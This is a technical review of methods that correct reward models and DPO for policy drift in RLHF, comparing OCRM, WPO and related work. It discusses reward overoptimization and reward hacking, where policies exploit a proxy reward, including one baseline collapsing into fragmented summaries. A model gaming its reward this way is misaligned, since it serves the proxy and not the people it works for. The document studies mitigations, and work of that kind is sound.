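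A fourth model with the same exact weights assigned to pairs at random would show how much of any difference comes from uneven step sizes. The comparison needs several seeds because Byrd and Lipton's identically weighted runs often disagreed. With 10,000 policy pairs, the standard error of an accuracy near 70% is about half a percentage point. Ackermann and colleagues varied the strength of their weights and compared the final policies' gold scores, but those scores also depend on PPO. The reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses would show directly whether the weights had changed it.

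## How much did corrected reward models improve results against a gold model?

Ackermann and colleagues measured how accurately a reweighted reward model judges the policy's own outputs only in a toy task where a response is a point on a plane. With language models, they graded the finished policies instead. Compared with ordinary training, OCRM raised the win rate by 9 to 28 percentage points on summarization and by 3 or 4 on chat. Most of these figures come from a single run each.

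### A response with two coordinates

The toy task has one prompt, and every response is a point in a square with sides running from −1.5 to 1.5. Ackermann and colleagues give the true reward as

$$r(a)=\big|\,\lVert a\rVert_2-0.7\,\big|+\sin(4\pi a_1)+\sin(6\pi a_2),$$

which has more than 50 peaks inside the square. The reward model is a network with a single hidden layer of four units. That comes to 17 parameters, far too few to trace so many peaks, so the model is badly misspecified. The data policy is a normal distribution around the center of the square, with a variance of 0.7 in each direction. The reward model trains for 50 epochs on labelled pairs from this policy, and PPO then optimizes a policy against it. Ordinary training keeps that reward model to the end. OCRM retrains it after every 200,000 samples, using the raw product of density ratios as the weight, with no flattening or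 cap.

Ackermann and colleagues measured accuracy by drawing pairs of points from the current policy and counting how often the reward model ranked them in the same order as the true reward. The first reward model ranked the data policy's points well, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved. The true reward rose for a while and then fell. The model retrained with OCRM was more accurate near the current policy, and the policy kept improving. After three rounds the policy was close to optimal, according to the paper, while ordinary PPO had stalled.

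It is hard to check how close the result is, because the paper's plot probably shows a rescaled reward. The formula reaches about 3.3 at its highest point in the square, but the plot's axis for the true reward ends near 1.2.

This experiment is the best evidence that the mechanism can work as the theory describes, because it shows that the weights made the reward model more accurate where the policy was and that the policy got better. But the task suits the method. The network has only 17 parameters, so it can't fit every pair, whereas a large network could do so in fifty epochs, and the weights would then lose most of their effect. The data policy also covers the whole square. Even in a corner, its density is about 1/25 of what it is at the center, so there are old pairs to weight up wherever the policy goes. If the policy had narrowed to a spot around the point (0.5, 0.5), with a standard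 deviation of 0.2 in each direction, it would be 2.3 nats from the data policy, and no density ratio could exceed 26. Language models move much further than that, into text that the old data hardly contain.

### The language model experiments

The language model experiments follow the gold-model method of Gao and colleagues. The gold model was Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, which at the time ranked first on RewardBench among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Ackermann and colleagues used two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR) and answering short chatbot-style requests (AlpacaFarm). To save computation, they kept only AlpacaFarm prompts of up to 512 tokens and answers of up to 106.

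For each task, they fine-tuned a base model on example answers for one epoch. The base models were Pythia, a family of openly released research models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 at 1.5 billion. The fine-tuned model then generated 278,496 pairs of responses to prompts from the same dataset, and the gold model picked the better response in each pair. The proxy reward model was initialized from the fine-tuned model, so it was usually the same size as the policy. For the largest policy, they used GRPO instead of PPO and, to save memory, a reward model built from the 1-billion-parameter Pythia.

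AlpacaFarm normally supplies separate prompts for fine-tuning, reward modeling and policy training, but Ackermann and colleagues merged them into one set. The prompt term in the weight therefore probably cancels, as the derivation assumes.

The main measure is the win rate, the share of validation prompts on which the gold model scores the policy's output higher than the dataset's reference answer. Ackermann and colleagues compared OCRM with four other methods. The first was PPO (or GRPO) with the original reward model, and the second was DPO on the same pairs. The third was WPO, a weighted form of DPO that is covered in the discussion of DPO. The fourth, RLP-SPG, also retrains the reward model for the current policy, but on synthetic labels. The policy writes ten answers to each prompt, and a smaller language model groups those that say the same thing. If the largest group has at least four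 answers, one of them becomes the "preferred" response, and an answer from another group becomes the "rejected" one. Hao Lang and colleagues had proposed RLP-SPG without publishing code, so Ackermann and colleagues wrote their own version.

The table gives win rates in percent from Ackermann and colleagues. The first row shows the mean and standard deviation over three seeds, each with its own fine-tuned model and preference data. The other rows come from single runs.

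| Task and model | Fine-tuned model only | DPO | PPO (GRPO for 6.9B) | RLP-SPG | OCRM, 2 rounds | OCRM, 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 17.8 ± 4.5 | 43.7 ± 0.7 | 62.9 ± 2.7 | 57.1 ± 9.7 | 71.4 ± 2.9 | 73.6 ± 1.7 |
| TL;DR, Qwen 1.5B | 31.6 | 76.1 | 80.5 | 72.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1 | 64.8 | 47.3 | – | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5 | 70.3 | 64.9 | – | 78.6 | 79.8 |
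| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5 | 12.4 | 21.3 | 23.6 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen 1.5B | 39.3 | 67.6 | 66.1 | 60.8 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

On summarization, PPO and three rounds of OCRM each trained on 300,000 samples, RLP-SPG and two rounds of OCRM on 200,000, and DPO on 100,000 because it got worse with longer training. Two rounds of OCRM beat PPO with a third fewer samples for both Pythia 1B and Qwen 1.5B, though the extra samples helped PPO little. In the three-seed runs, the two methods performed similarly up to 100,000 samples, when OCRM first reweights its data, and after that OCRM improved while PPO stagnated.

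### How large is the gain?

The three-seed result is the most reliable. OCRM leads PPO by 10.7 points, with a standard error of about 1.8 points based on the reported spreads. This lead is very unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of seeds.

OCRM's biggest gain, 28.1 points, was with Pythia 2.8B, but PPO did surprisingly badly there. It won 47.3% of comparisons, fewer than with the much smaller Pythia 1B and fewer than DPO with the same 2.8B model. PPO used the same default KL penalty for both sizes, which turned out not to be its best setting even for the 1B model. The gain is probably due as much to a poorly tuned baseline as to OCRM.

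OCRM's lead on summarization is more consistent when measured against the better of PPO and DPO for each model, at 10.7, 9.1, 10.6 and 9.5 points. Similar gains from four models of different sizes are more convincing than a gain from any single run.

The chat results are much weaker. Three rounds of OCRM beat PPO by 3.2 points with Pythia and 3.4 with Qwen. They beat the best baseline in the table by 0.9 points with Pythia (RLP-SPG) and 1.9 with Qwen (DPO). If chat runs varied as much as the three-seed summarization runs, the difference between two independent single runs would have a standard deviation of about 3 points. Chat runs may vary more. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) reports a standard deviation of 5.1 points over three seeds for the same Qwen model trained on AlpacaFarm with a variant of GRPO. The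 chat gains all favor OCRM, but each is small enough to be due to chance.

Ackermann and colleagues say in their abstract that OCRM "performs significantly better than standard RLHF methods and baselines." The summarization results support that claim, but it is too strong for chat.

The win rate compares each policy with a fixed set of reference answers, so it doesn't measure how often OCRM's output would beat PPO's on the same prompt. The gold model's scores also aren't human judgments. For one of the paper's sample posts, written by someone whose dog may have eaten a bar of chocolate, the gold model scored the human summary −12.7, below the summaries by PPO (−9.43), DPO (−9.75) and OCRM (−7.06). Ackermann and colleagues say that in this setting they care more about the gold score than about actual human preferences, and no people graded the outputs.

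### GPT-4.1 nano as labeller and judge

To get closer to human feedback, Ackermann and colleagues repeated the Pythia 1B summarization experiment with GPT-4.1 nano, a small general-purpose OpenAI model, in place of the gold model. Given a post and two summaries, the model had to pick the better one, even if neither was good. They used it to label the training pairs and to judge the final policies' summaries against the reference summaries.

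| Method | Win rate according to GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model only | 30.1% |
| PPO | 57.0% |
| OCRM, 2 rounds | 62.9% |
| OCRM, 3 rounds | 70.4% |

With a language model as the judge, OCRM's gain over PPO is 13.4 points, slightly more than with the Skywork model, again from one run. The change of judge matters because a gold reward model gives each response a single score, so its choices all fit one ranking. A language model that compares two texts may, like a group of people, prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no reward model could reproduce all three choices.

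GPT-4.1 nano slightly favored whichever summary came first, so for the final evaluation the team showed it each pair in both orders and counted a tie if its answers disagreed. They describe this check only for evaluation, so the training labels may still contain the bias, which would make them noisier and more like human labels.

As in the main experiments, the same model produced both the labels and the grades, so this test also lacked a judge that had no part in the training. Ono and colleagues ran that check on their own method and several baselines, though not on OCRM, by having three different models grade the same Pythia 1B checkpoints. The order of the methods stayed the same, but the win rates changed a lot. Their own method won 60.0% according to Skywork, 78.5% according to GPT-4.1 nano and 43.7% according to Gemma 3. OCRM's ranking above PPO might also hold with other judges, but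 a gain of 10.7 points shouldn't be read as a prediction of how many more people would prefer its output.

### Less data, more rounds

Ackermann and colleagues also trained on 25,000, 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 preference pairs for summarization, using Pythia 1B and two rounds of OCRM. In their plots, performance declined gradually as the data shrank, and OCRM consistently outperformed PPO. DPO did better than both when there were few pairs.

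Importance weighting should work least well on small datasets, where a few heavily weighted pairs dominate the fit. This experiment can't show whether it does, because the team flattened the weights so much that all pairs counted almost equally. Such weights add almost no variance at any dataset size.

Another single run extended the loop to five rounds:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.7% |
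| OCRM, 2 rounds | 68.6% |
| OCRM, 3 rounds | 71.7% |
| OCRM, 4 rounds | 74.4% |
| OCRM, 5 rounds | 74.9% |

Each round adds 100,000 samples of policy training, and the paper doesn't report whether PPO also had 500,000 samples. After the second round, the gains per round were 3.1, 2.7 and 0.5 points. This looks like saturation, but one run isn't enough to distinguish a plateau from noise of a point or two.

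The score must eventually plateau because every new reward model learns from the same old judgments. But policy training might have levelled off at this score anyway, for other reasons. A run with fresh labels at round five would distinguish between these explanations.

### Diversity and run time

Heavy optimization often makes a policy's answers less varied, and a method that trains the policy harder could do the same. To check, Ackermann and colleagues had each of their Qwen chat models write 20 answers to each of 256 validation prompts. They then grouped answers with the same meaning, using a language model trained to recognize when one text implies another. PPO's answers fell into 11.90 groups per prompt on average, compared with 11.72 for two rounds of OCRM and 11.31 for three rounds, which is 5% fewer than PPO. The paper gives no figure for the fine-tuned model that all three policies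 started from, so it's unclear how this loss of variety compares with the loss from PPO itself.

OCRM takes somewhat longer than PPO. On eight A100 GPUs, with Pythia 1B, the stages took this many minutes:

| Method | First reward model | Policy training | Reweighting and retraining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 300,000 samples | 42 | 507 | – | 549 |
| OCRM, 3 rounds | 42 | 507 | 104 | 653 |

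The added time is 19%. On the same figures, two rounds of OCRM would take 432 minutes, less than the full PPO run, and they scored higher. The fifth round takes another 221 minutes and added half a point in the experiment above. All these times are short compared with a new round of human labelling, so OCRM would be worth using even for a modest gain, if the gain is real.

### A later test with another algorithm

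There seem to be no independent replications. The closest thing is an experiment in the appendix of a paper by Ono and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the OCRM paper. Their paper is mainly about SignCert-PO, a different remedy that leaves the reward model unchanged. SignCert-PO calculates how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to flip a response's advantage from positive to negative. If a small change is enough, the method shrinks or reverses that response's contribution to the policy update.

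The experiment used Pythia 1B, TL;DR and the Skywork gold model, like the main OCRM experiment. The baseline was Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO, with eight responses per prompt. The preference data had about 116,000 pairs, less than half as many as in the OCRM paper. For OCRM, the team retrained the reward model every 100,000 samples in a 300,000-sample run. The table also includes BSPO, Dai and colleagues' method, which restricts the policy to familiar tokens, and AdvPO, which lowers the reward where the reward model is uncertain. Figures without a spread come from one seed.

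| Method | Win rate after training |
|---|---|
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0 ± 5.4% |
| BSPO | 40.4 ± 1.2% |
| AdvPO | 47.0 ± 2.6% |
| DPO | 49.2% |
| Dr.GRPO with OCRM | 57.6% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 ± 2.0% |
| SignCert-PO with OCRM | 62.3% |

Adding OCRM to Dr.GRPO raised the win rate by 36.6 points, more than three times the gain over PPO in the original experiment, mainly because the Dr.GRPO baseline collapsed. Its win rate peaked at 55.8% on average during training and then fell to 21.0%. In one of the paper's samples, its summary had turned into a string of fragments separated by slashes. OCRM finished only 1.8 points above the baseline's peak. With 512 evaluation prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points from the choice of prompts alone.

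A developer who stopped Dr.GRPO at its peak would therefore have done nearly as well as with OCRM. Finding that peak takes a gold model or fresh human judgments, so protection against collapse is still useful. The benefit in the original experiment was different, since PPO levelled off there and OCRM surpassed it. The two runs may also differ in length. The 21.0% is Dr.GRPO's score after 2,000 training steps, and Ono and colleagues don't convert steps into samples. If Dr.GRPO trained for longer than the run with OCRM, it had more time to get worse.

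Training on more preference data from the fine-tuned model worked about as well as OCRM. When Ono and colleagues generated five times as many of these pairs, plain Dr.GRPO reached a 63.3% win rate in one run, with no correction for the policy's movement. This is what we would expect from Ge and colleagues' analysis if the reward model were close to correctly specified. But a misspecified model would also gain from less noisy training, so the result doesn't settle whether the model was misspecified. It does suggest that part of the problem in this setup was a shortage of data. The win rate was 55.3% with ten times as many pairs and 64.1% with twenty times as many, which gives an idea of how much single runs vary here.

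It is unclear exactly which method this test used. The paper's related work section correctly describes OCRM as importance weighting, but its appendix says that OCRM retrains the reward model on responses from the current policy, which would be a different method and would require new labels. This is most likely loose wording, since Ackermann is an author of both this paper and the OCRM paper.

### Did the reward model get more accurate?

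Ackermann and colleagues say in their abstract that their method, OCRM, "results in a more accurate RM" (reward model). They showed this directly in the toy task. For language models, they report the policies' gold scores and win rates, but apparently not how often the reweighted reward model agrees with the gold model on the policy's own responses. A better policy is at best indirect evidence of a more accurate reward model, because OCRM changes more than the reward model.

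Every 50 training steps, Ono and colleagues measured how often the proxy and the gold model ranked pairs of the current policy's responses the same way. With Dr.GRPO and Pythia 1B, agreement averaged 52.9% over training, barely above chance, and fell toward 50% as the policy moved away from its starting point. With Qwen 1.5B, it averaged 65.8%. Pythia's policies also ended with much lower win rates than Qwen's, which fits the idea that a reward model's accuracy on the current policy's responses determines how much training can improve the policy.

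But a higher average for OCRM than for PPO would not alone show that reweighting works. SignCert-PO raised the average agreement with Pythia to as much as 64.6% without changing the reward model, because it steered the policy toward responses the model could judge. The comparison of weighted and unweighted reward models proposed in the previous section avoids this problem because all the models score the same responses.

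A gold model would also make it easy to estimate how much a perfect correction could improve results. At each retraining step, it could label fresh pairs from the current policy without human annotators, and a reward model trained on those pairs would perform roughly as well as a perfectly corrected one. For example, if PPO won 63% of comparisons, OCRM 74% and the freshly labelled version 95%, reweighting would recover about a third of the available gain. If the freshly labelled version won only 75%, reweighting would recover nearly all of it. Neither of the two papers reports such a run.

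## What happens when DPO weights each pair by the policy's own likelihood?

DPO has no separate reward model, so a developer correcting for drift has to put the weights into the loss that trains the policy. Zhou and colleagues did this in 2024 with weighted preference optimization (WPO), which weights each pair by how likely the current policy is to write its two responses, without using the data policy's likelihoods.

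### From resampling to a weight

The weight comes from the thought experiment described earlier, in which the current policy writes pairs of responses and the developer keeps only those labeled in the dataset. (Zhou and colleagues assume that no pair appears with opposite labels.) Each recorded pair then occurs in proportion to $\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)$, and ordinary DPO on the kept pairs would train the policy on its own text.

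Nobody could run this procedure, because two freshly sampled responses almost never match a recorded pair word for word. But multiplying the loss of each recorded pair by its expected frequency gives the same result:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WPO}}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}w(x_i,y_{w,i})\,w(x_i,y_{l,i})\,\log\sigma(m_i),\qquad w(x,y)=\pi(y\mid x),$$

where $m_i$ is DPO's score difference for pair $i$. DPO computes the policy's probabilities at every training step anyway, so the weights can follow the policy continuously at almost no cost. The gradient treats them as constants. If it didn't, the policy could lower its loss just by making the recorded responses improbable.

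The raw product is useless as a weight. A response of 200 tokens with a typical token probability of 0.5 has a probability of about $10^{-60}$, and another response may be many orders of magnitude away from that. Zhou and colleagues therefore use the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

$$w(x,y)=\exp\left(\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}\log\pi(t_k\mid x,t_{<k})\right).$$

Averaging log-probabilities over a response's $T$ tokens raises its likelihood to the power $1/T$, which flattens the weights. The same averaging left almost no correction when applied to density ratios, but token probabilities vary much more than token ratios do, so the weights still differ between responses. A response with an average token probability of 0.6 counts twice as much as one with 0.3, although over 200 tokens their actual probabilities differ by a factor of about $10^{60}$.

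### Correcting for the policy's confidence

The geometric mean is also flawed, because it depends on how predictable the answer to a prompt is. Suppose that on prompt A every token is a choice between two options with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A long response that the policy samples there gets a weight of about 0.72. On prompt B, every token is a choice among three options with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a sampled response gets about 0.36. Both responses are typical of the policy, yet a pair on prompt A would count about four times as much as a pair on prompt B, because the weights of the two responses in a pair are multiplied.

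Zhou and colleagues wanted the policy's own responses to have a weight of 1 everywhere. Sampling reference responses during training would be expensive, so they rescale each token's probability using the policy's other options at that position. Greedy alignment divides by the probability of the likeliest token:

$$w_{\text{greedy}}(x,y)=\exp\left(\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(t_k\mid x,t_{<k})}{\max_v\pi(v\mid x,t_{<k})}\right).$$

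Sampled alignment, their default, divides by the expected probability of a token drawn from the policy, which is the sum of the squared probabilities:

$$w_{\text{sampled}}(x,y)=\exp\left(\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(t_k\mid x,t_{<k})}{\sum_v\pi(v\mid x,t_{<k})^2}\right).$$

The policy's own responses on prompts A and B get weights of 0.80 and 0.71 with greedy alignment, and 0.88 and 0.94 with sampled alignment. Sampling narrows the gap between the prompts from 0.09 to 0.06 and reverses its direction. The sampled-alignment weights are still a little below 1 because the average of a logarithm is lower than the logarithm of the average.

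A weight is easy to work out for a very short pair. Suppose that two recorded answers have three tokens each and share the first two. The policy gives the first token a probability of 0.9 (the alternative has 0.1) and the second a probability of 0.5 (the alternatives have 0.3 and 0.2). For the third token, one answer takes an option with a probability of 0.2 and the other takes the remaining option, with 0.8. The plain weight of the first answer is $(0.9\times0.5\times0.2)^{1/3}=0.45$. For sampled alignment, the sums of squares at the three positions are 0.82, 0.38 and 0.68, so the weight is

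$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.82}\cdot\frac{0.5}{0.38}\cdot\frac{0.2}{0.68}\right)^{1/3}=0.75.$$

| Weight | Answer with the unlikely ending | Answer with the likely ending | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Greedy | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Sampled | 0.75 | 1.19 | 0.90 |

### Results from 2024

Zhou and colleagues tested WPO on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B Instruct, with five random seeds per setting. They used two sets of training pairs. The first was UltraFeedback, which has about 63,000 comparisons between responses that other models had written. The second was a hybrid set. For each UltraFeedback prompt, the starting model wrote five responses and GPT-4 Turbo wrote one. GPT-4 Turbo then scored all six, and the team formed pairs from the scores.

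The main measure was AlpacaEval 2, in which an automatic judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. On MT-bench, a set of 80 harder questions, GPT-4 compared WPO's outputs directly with DPO's. The table gives percentages, with standard deviations over the seeds.

| Model and training pairs | Before training | DPO | WPO | WPO against DPO on MT-bench |
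|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 9.5 | 20.6 ± 0.7 | 24.4 ± 1.4 | 60.1 |
| Llama 3, UltraFeedback | 26.0 | 28.2 ± 0.5 | 33.8 ± 1.3 | 58.1 |
| Mistral, hybrid | 9.5 | 37.9 ± 1.2 | 42.0 ± 1.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3, hybrid | 26.0 | 44.2 ± 1.2 | 45.8 ± 1.3 | 54.8 |

The gains on UltraFeedback are 3.8 and 5.6 points, at least five times their standard errors, so random variation between training seeds can't explain them. The gain for Llama 3 on the hybrid pairs is only about twice its standard error. Better data helped far more than weighting: with DPO, moving from UltraFeedback to the hybrid pairs added 17.3 points for Mistral and 16.0 for Llama 3. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that WPO doesn't close the gap between old pairs and pairs that include the policy's own responses.

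The size of the gain depends on alignment. With Mistral on UltraFeedback, the plain geometric mean reached 22.0%, greedy alignment 23.0% and sampled alignment 24.4%. The plain geometric mean gained only 1.4 points over DPO, about the same as the spread between seeds.

WPO's weights can also multiply other losses. Zhou and colleagues tried three with Mistral on UltraFeedback:

- IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one. Weighting raised its win rate from 25.0% to 29.4%.
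- SimPO drops the reference model and scores a response by its average token log-probability. Its win rate went from 21.5% to 21.9%.
- KTO learns from single responses marked as good or bad. Each response gets its own weight, and the weights of the good and the bad responses in a batch each add up to 1. The win rate rose from 14.9% to 21.1%.

The KTO and SimPO comparisons aren't clean, because the unweighted baselines were checkpoints released by each method's developers. Unweighted IPO also did slightly better than weighted DPO, so changing the loss helped at least as much here as adding the weights.

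DPO's win rate fell sharply after two epochs on UltraFeedback, while WPO's held up for all five. Even at its best epoch, DPO was below WPO. But on a standard set of six knowledge and reasoning tests, WPO's average was lower than DPO's in all four settings, by 0.2 to 1.4 points. The largest loss was in grade-school mathematics, where Llama 3 scored 75.8% before training, 75.1% after DPO on the hybrid pairs and 66.7% after WPO.

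### Why the losing response matters most

To find out which weight matters more, Zhou and colleagues also trained with only the winner's weight, $w(x,y_w)$, and with only the loser's, $w(x,y_l)$. The loser's weight alone did about as well as full WPO, which uses both. The winner's weight alone always did worse than full WPO, and in most settings it did worse than unweighted DPO.

The gradient for one pair shows where the two responses differ:

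$$\nabla\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,w(x,y_w)\,w(x,y_l)\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

Each training step raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. Lowering the loser's probability changes the policy's behavior only if the policy would otherwise write something like it. Going from $10^{-40}$ to $10^{-60}$ accomplishes nothing and can still disturb the probabilities of other text. Weighting by the loser's likelihood shrinks these wasted steps. But the policy can learn the most from good answers it would hardly ever write, and weighting by the winner's likelihood shrinks the updates from those answers in favor of ones it already writes.

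The loser's weight probably also slows training on a pair, because it falls as training lowers the loser's probability. DPO's factor $\sigma(-m)$ has a similar effect, but it acts late at $\beta=0.01$, the setting Zhou and colleagues used. The factor starts at 0.5 and drops to 0.05 only when $m$ reaches 3, which requires the two log ratios to be 300 nats apart. If that whole gap came from a drop in the log-probability of a 200-token loser, the loser's plain weight would fall to 22% of its initial value, and the pair's gradient would shrink accordingly. This would explain why WPO tolerated extra epochs better, though the experiments don't separate this effect from that of emphasizing responses the policy writes.

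The finding casts doubt on the idea that WPO works by simulating the current policy's pairs. The density-ratio weight for such pairs includes a factor for each response, regardless of which one won. If dropping the winner's factor doesn't hurt performance, then matching the distribution of pairs can't be the main source of the gain. Using the loser's factor alone corresponds to a different target distribution, in which the losing responses come from the current policy and the better ones come from another source.

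### The missing data policy

Ackermann and colleagues object that WPO's weight isn't a correct off-policy correction in the first place. With $\pi_1$ the data policy and $\pi_i$ the current one, the theoretical WPO weight is

$$\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)=\underbrace{\frac{\pi_i(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}}_{\text{correct weight}}\cdot\;\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x).$$

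The extra factor is harmless only if the data policy was equally likely to write any response, which is true of no trained language model. The thought experiment therefore keeps mostly pairs that are likely under both policies.

The error is largest on text that was rare in the data but has become common under the current policy, such as the padded answers in the earlier example. This is also the text where a correction matters most. The rescaled variants have the same problem because they also use only the current policy's probabilities.

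WPO's best defence is that the data policy is often unknown, as it is for UltraFeedback. Ackermann and colleagues accept that assuming a uniform data policy may be reasonable then, but say developers usually have access to the data policy. Laboratories that sample their own pairs do have that access, but people who download a public dataset are much less likely to.

Sampled alignment also corrects part of the error. If the current policy had generated the data, the correct weight would be 1 for every pair. The raw product would instead favor the responses to which the policy assigns the highest probability, while the aligned weight would stay close to 1 on any long response the policy generates. The aligned weight is better understood as a score for how typical a response is of the policy than as a density ratio. Such a score retains most of the data. If half the pairs had weight 0.8 and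 half had weight 0.2, the effective sample size would be 74%, compared with 1.8% for exact weights in the padding example.

### Reruns by other groups

Ackermann and colleagues ran both WPO and DPO in their gold-model experiments. The table gives the win rates against reference answers, in percent. Only the first row's figures are averages over three seeds.

| Task and model | DPO | WPO | Difference |
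|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 43.7 ± 0.7 | 47.0 ± 2.2 | +3.3 |
| TL;DR, Qwen 1.5B | 76.1 | 77.1 | +1.0 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8 | 64.5 | −0.3 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3 | 71.5 | +1.2 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4 | 10.9 | −1.5 |
| Chat, Qwen 1.5B | 67.6 | 64.5 | −3.1 |

WPO won three of its six comparisons with DPO and lost three, with an average difference of 0.1 points, although the WPO paper claims "a consistent improvement on the performance of DPO" in its experiments. The three-seed result does favor WPO, by about two and a half standard errors, but the other differences are within what a change of seed could produce. WPO wasn't more stable either, since both methods got worse with longer training.

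Two features of this test may have worked against WPO. Ackermann and colleagues implemented only the length-normalized weight, the one variant they found in the public code. It appears to be the version without alignment, which gained the least in the original ablation. Their pairs also came from the fine-tuned model that DPO and WPO started from, so the data matched the policy at first and a mismatch developed only as training changed the policy. In contrast, UltraFeedback's responses came from other models and differed from the policy's own from the start.

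In the latest test, *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained two speech models, CosyVoice and GPT-SoVITS, which generate speech as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model generates text. In every pair, the winner was expert speech, either a real recording or the output of a stronger synthesizer called Qwen3-TTS, and the loser was the model's own attempt. They measured the word error rate, the percentage of words that are wrong when the speech is transcribed. Before training, CosyVoice scored 3.87% on the LibriTTS test set and 4.27% on SEED, and GPT-SoVITS scored 9.50% on LibriTTS and 4.27% on SEED.

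| Model, winning speech and $\beta$ | LibriTTS, DPO | LibriTTS, WPO | SEED, DPO | SEED, WPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice, recordings, 0.1 | 4.59 | 4.81 | 6.33 | 6.58 |
| CosyVoice, recordings, 0.01 | 29.78 | 25.57 | 63.02 | 49.08 |
| CosyVoice, Qwen3-TTS, 0.1 | 3.27 | 3.22 | 2.60 | 3.29 |
| GPT-SoVITS, recordings, 0.1 | 18.12 | 13.03 | 5.25 | 4.58 |
| GPT-SoVITS, Qwen3-TTS, 0.1 | 7.54 | 7.59 | 4.46 | 4.77 |

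Vu and colleagues also tried a two-phase schedule that begins with preferred responses made of an expert opening and the model's own continuation. Across both schedules at $\beta=0.1$, WPO had the lower error rate in 7 of 16 comparisons. These are single measurements, and many of the differences are tiny.

WPO clearly beat DPO only where DPO did serious damage, and WPO did damage in those cases too. The likelihoods are consistent with WPO limiting how far DPO moves the model. With CosyVoice at $\beta=0.01$, DPO lowered the log-probability of the original model's own speech by 22.3 nats per token, and WPO lowered it by 8.4. With GPT-SoVITS and real recordings, the drops were 2.7 and 0.5. WPO had little else to improve in this setup because the losers already came from the model, and the winner's weight, which hurt in the tests by Zhou and colleagues, reduced the influence of expert speech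 to which the model gave low probability. Two other objectives, which score the winner and the loser separately, kept CosyVoice's error rate below its starting level at both values of $\beta$.

### Pairs from the model itself

One can also sample pairs from the policy instead of simulating them, and have a reward model or another language model label them. Much of the later work on DPO took this approach. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists more than 20 methods under online learning, where training data keep arriving as the policy changes.

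Whether a model's own responses make better training data depends on what they replace. Zhou and colleagues found that WPO did slightly better with Mistral on other models' pairs than on Mistral's own, while Llama 3 did better on its own pairs. They attribute the Mistral result to the low quality of its samples. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, ran a larger comparison of four offline methods, including DPO. They trained on either a dataset's responses or new ones from the starting model, with the same reward model scoring both. On UltraFeedback, most of the methods did best with the model's own responses. On Magpie-Air, which a stronger model wrote, most did best with the dataset's responses.

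A simpler test in the same paper suggests why. Matrenok and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate the preferred responses in each dataset. Training on UltraFeedback's lowered the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 18.1% to 9.8%, while training on Magpie-Air's raised it to 23.0%. UltraFeedback's preferred responses were therefore worse than what the model wrote unaided. A weight that favors text the policy already finds likely is a sensible filter for such data, and Zhou and colleagues ran all their main experiments on UltraFeedback or its prompts. On a dataset like Magpie-Air, the same weight would reduce the influence of many answers worth copying, so weighting only the losing response would be safer.

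## Does a density ratio reduce overoptimization in DPO?

Nguyen et al. (NeurIPS 2025) multiply the DPO loss by the full density ratio, including the denominator that WPO leaves out. They aim to prevent overoptimization, which occurs in DPO even though it has no separate reward model to exploit.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO, IPO and SLiC on Reddit summarization, using Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of $\beta$ for each loss. SLiC's loss stops widening the gap between the preferred and rejected summaries once it reaches a fixed margin. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the policy moved away from the reference model, the win rate rose and then fell, and the curve that Gao and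 colleagues had found for reinforcement learning fitted it well. With weak penalties (small $\beta$), most runs of the largest model peaked a quarter of the way through the first epoch, so memorizing repeated pairs can't explain the decline.

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the log ratios of two recorded responses. Suppose that the data contain one pair for some prompt:

| | Recorded winner | Recorded loser | Responses not in the data |
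|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Policy A | 0.594 | 0.006 | 0.40 |
| Policy B | 0.0297 | 0.0003 | 0.97 |

Under both policies the winner is 99 times as likely as the loser, so the DPO loss is the same. But policy B nearly always writes something that no annotator has judged. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result, assuming that no response appears in two pairs and that the policy has a separate parameter for each response. DPO's loss approaches its minimum whenever the losers' probabilities go to zero and the winners keep some probability. A larger $\beta$ slows the approach to such a policy but doesn't change where it ends.

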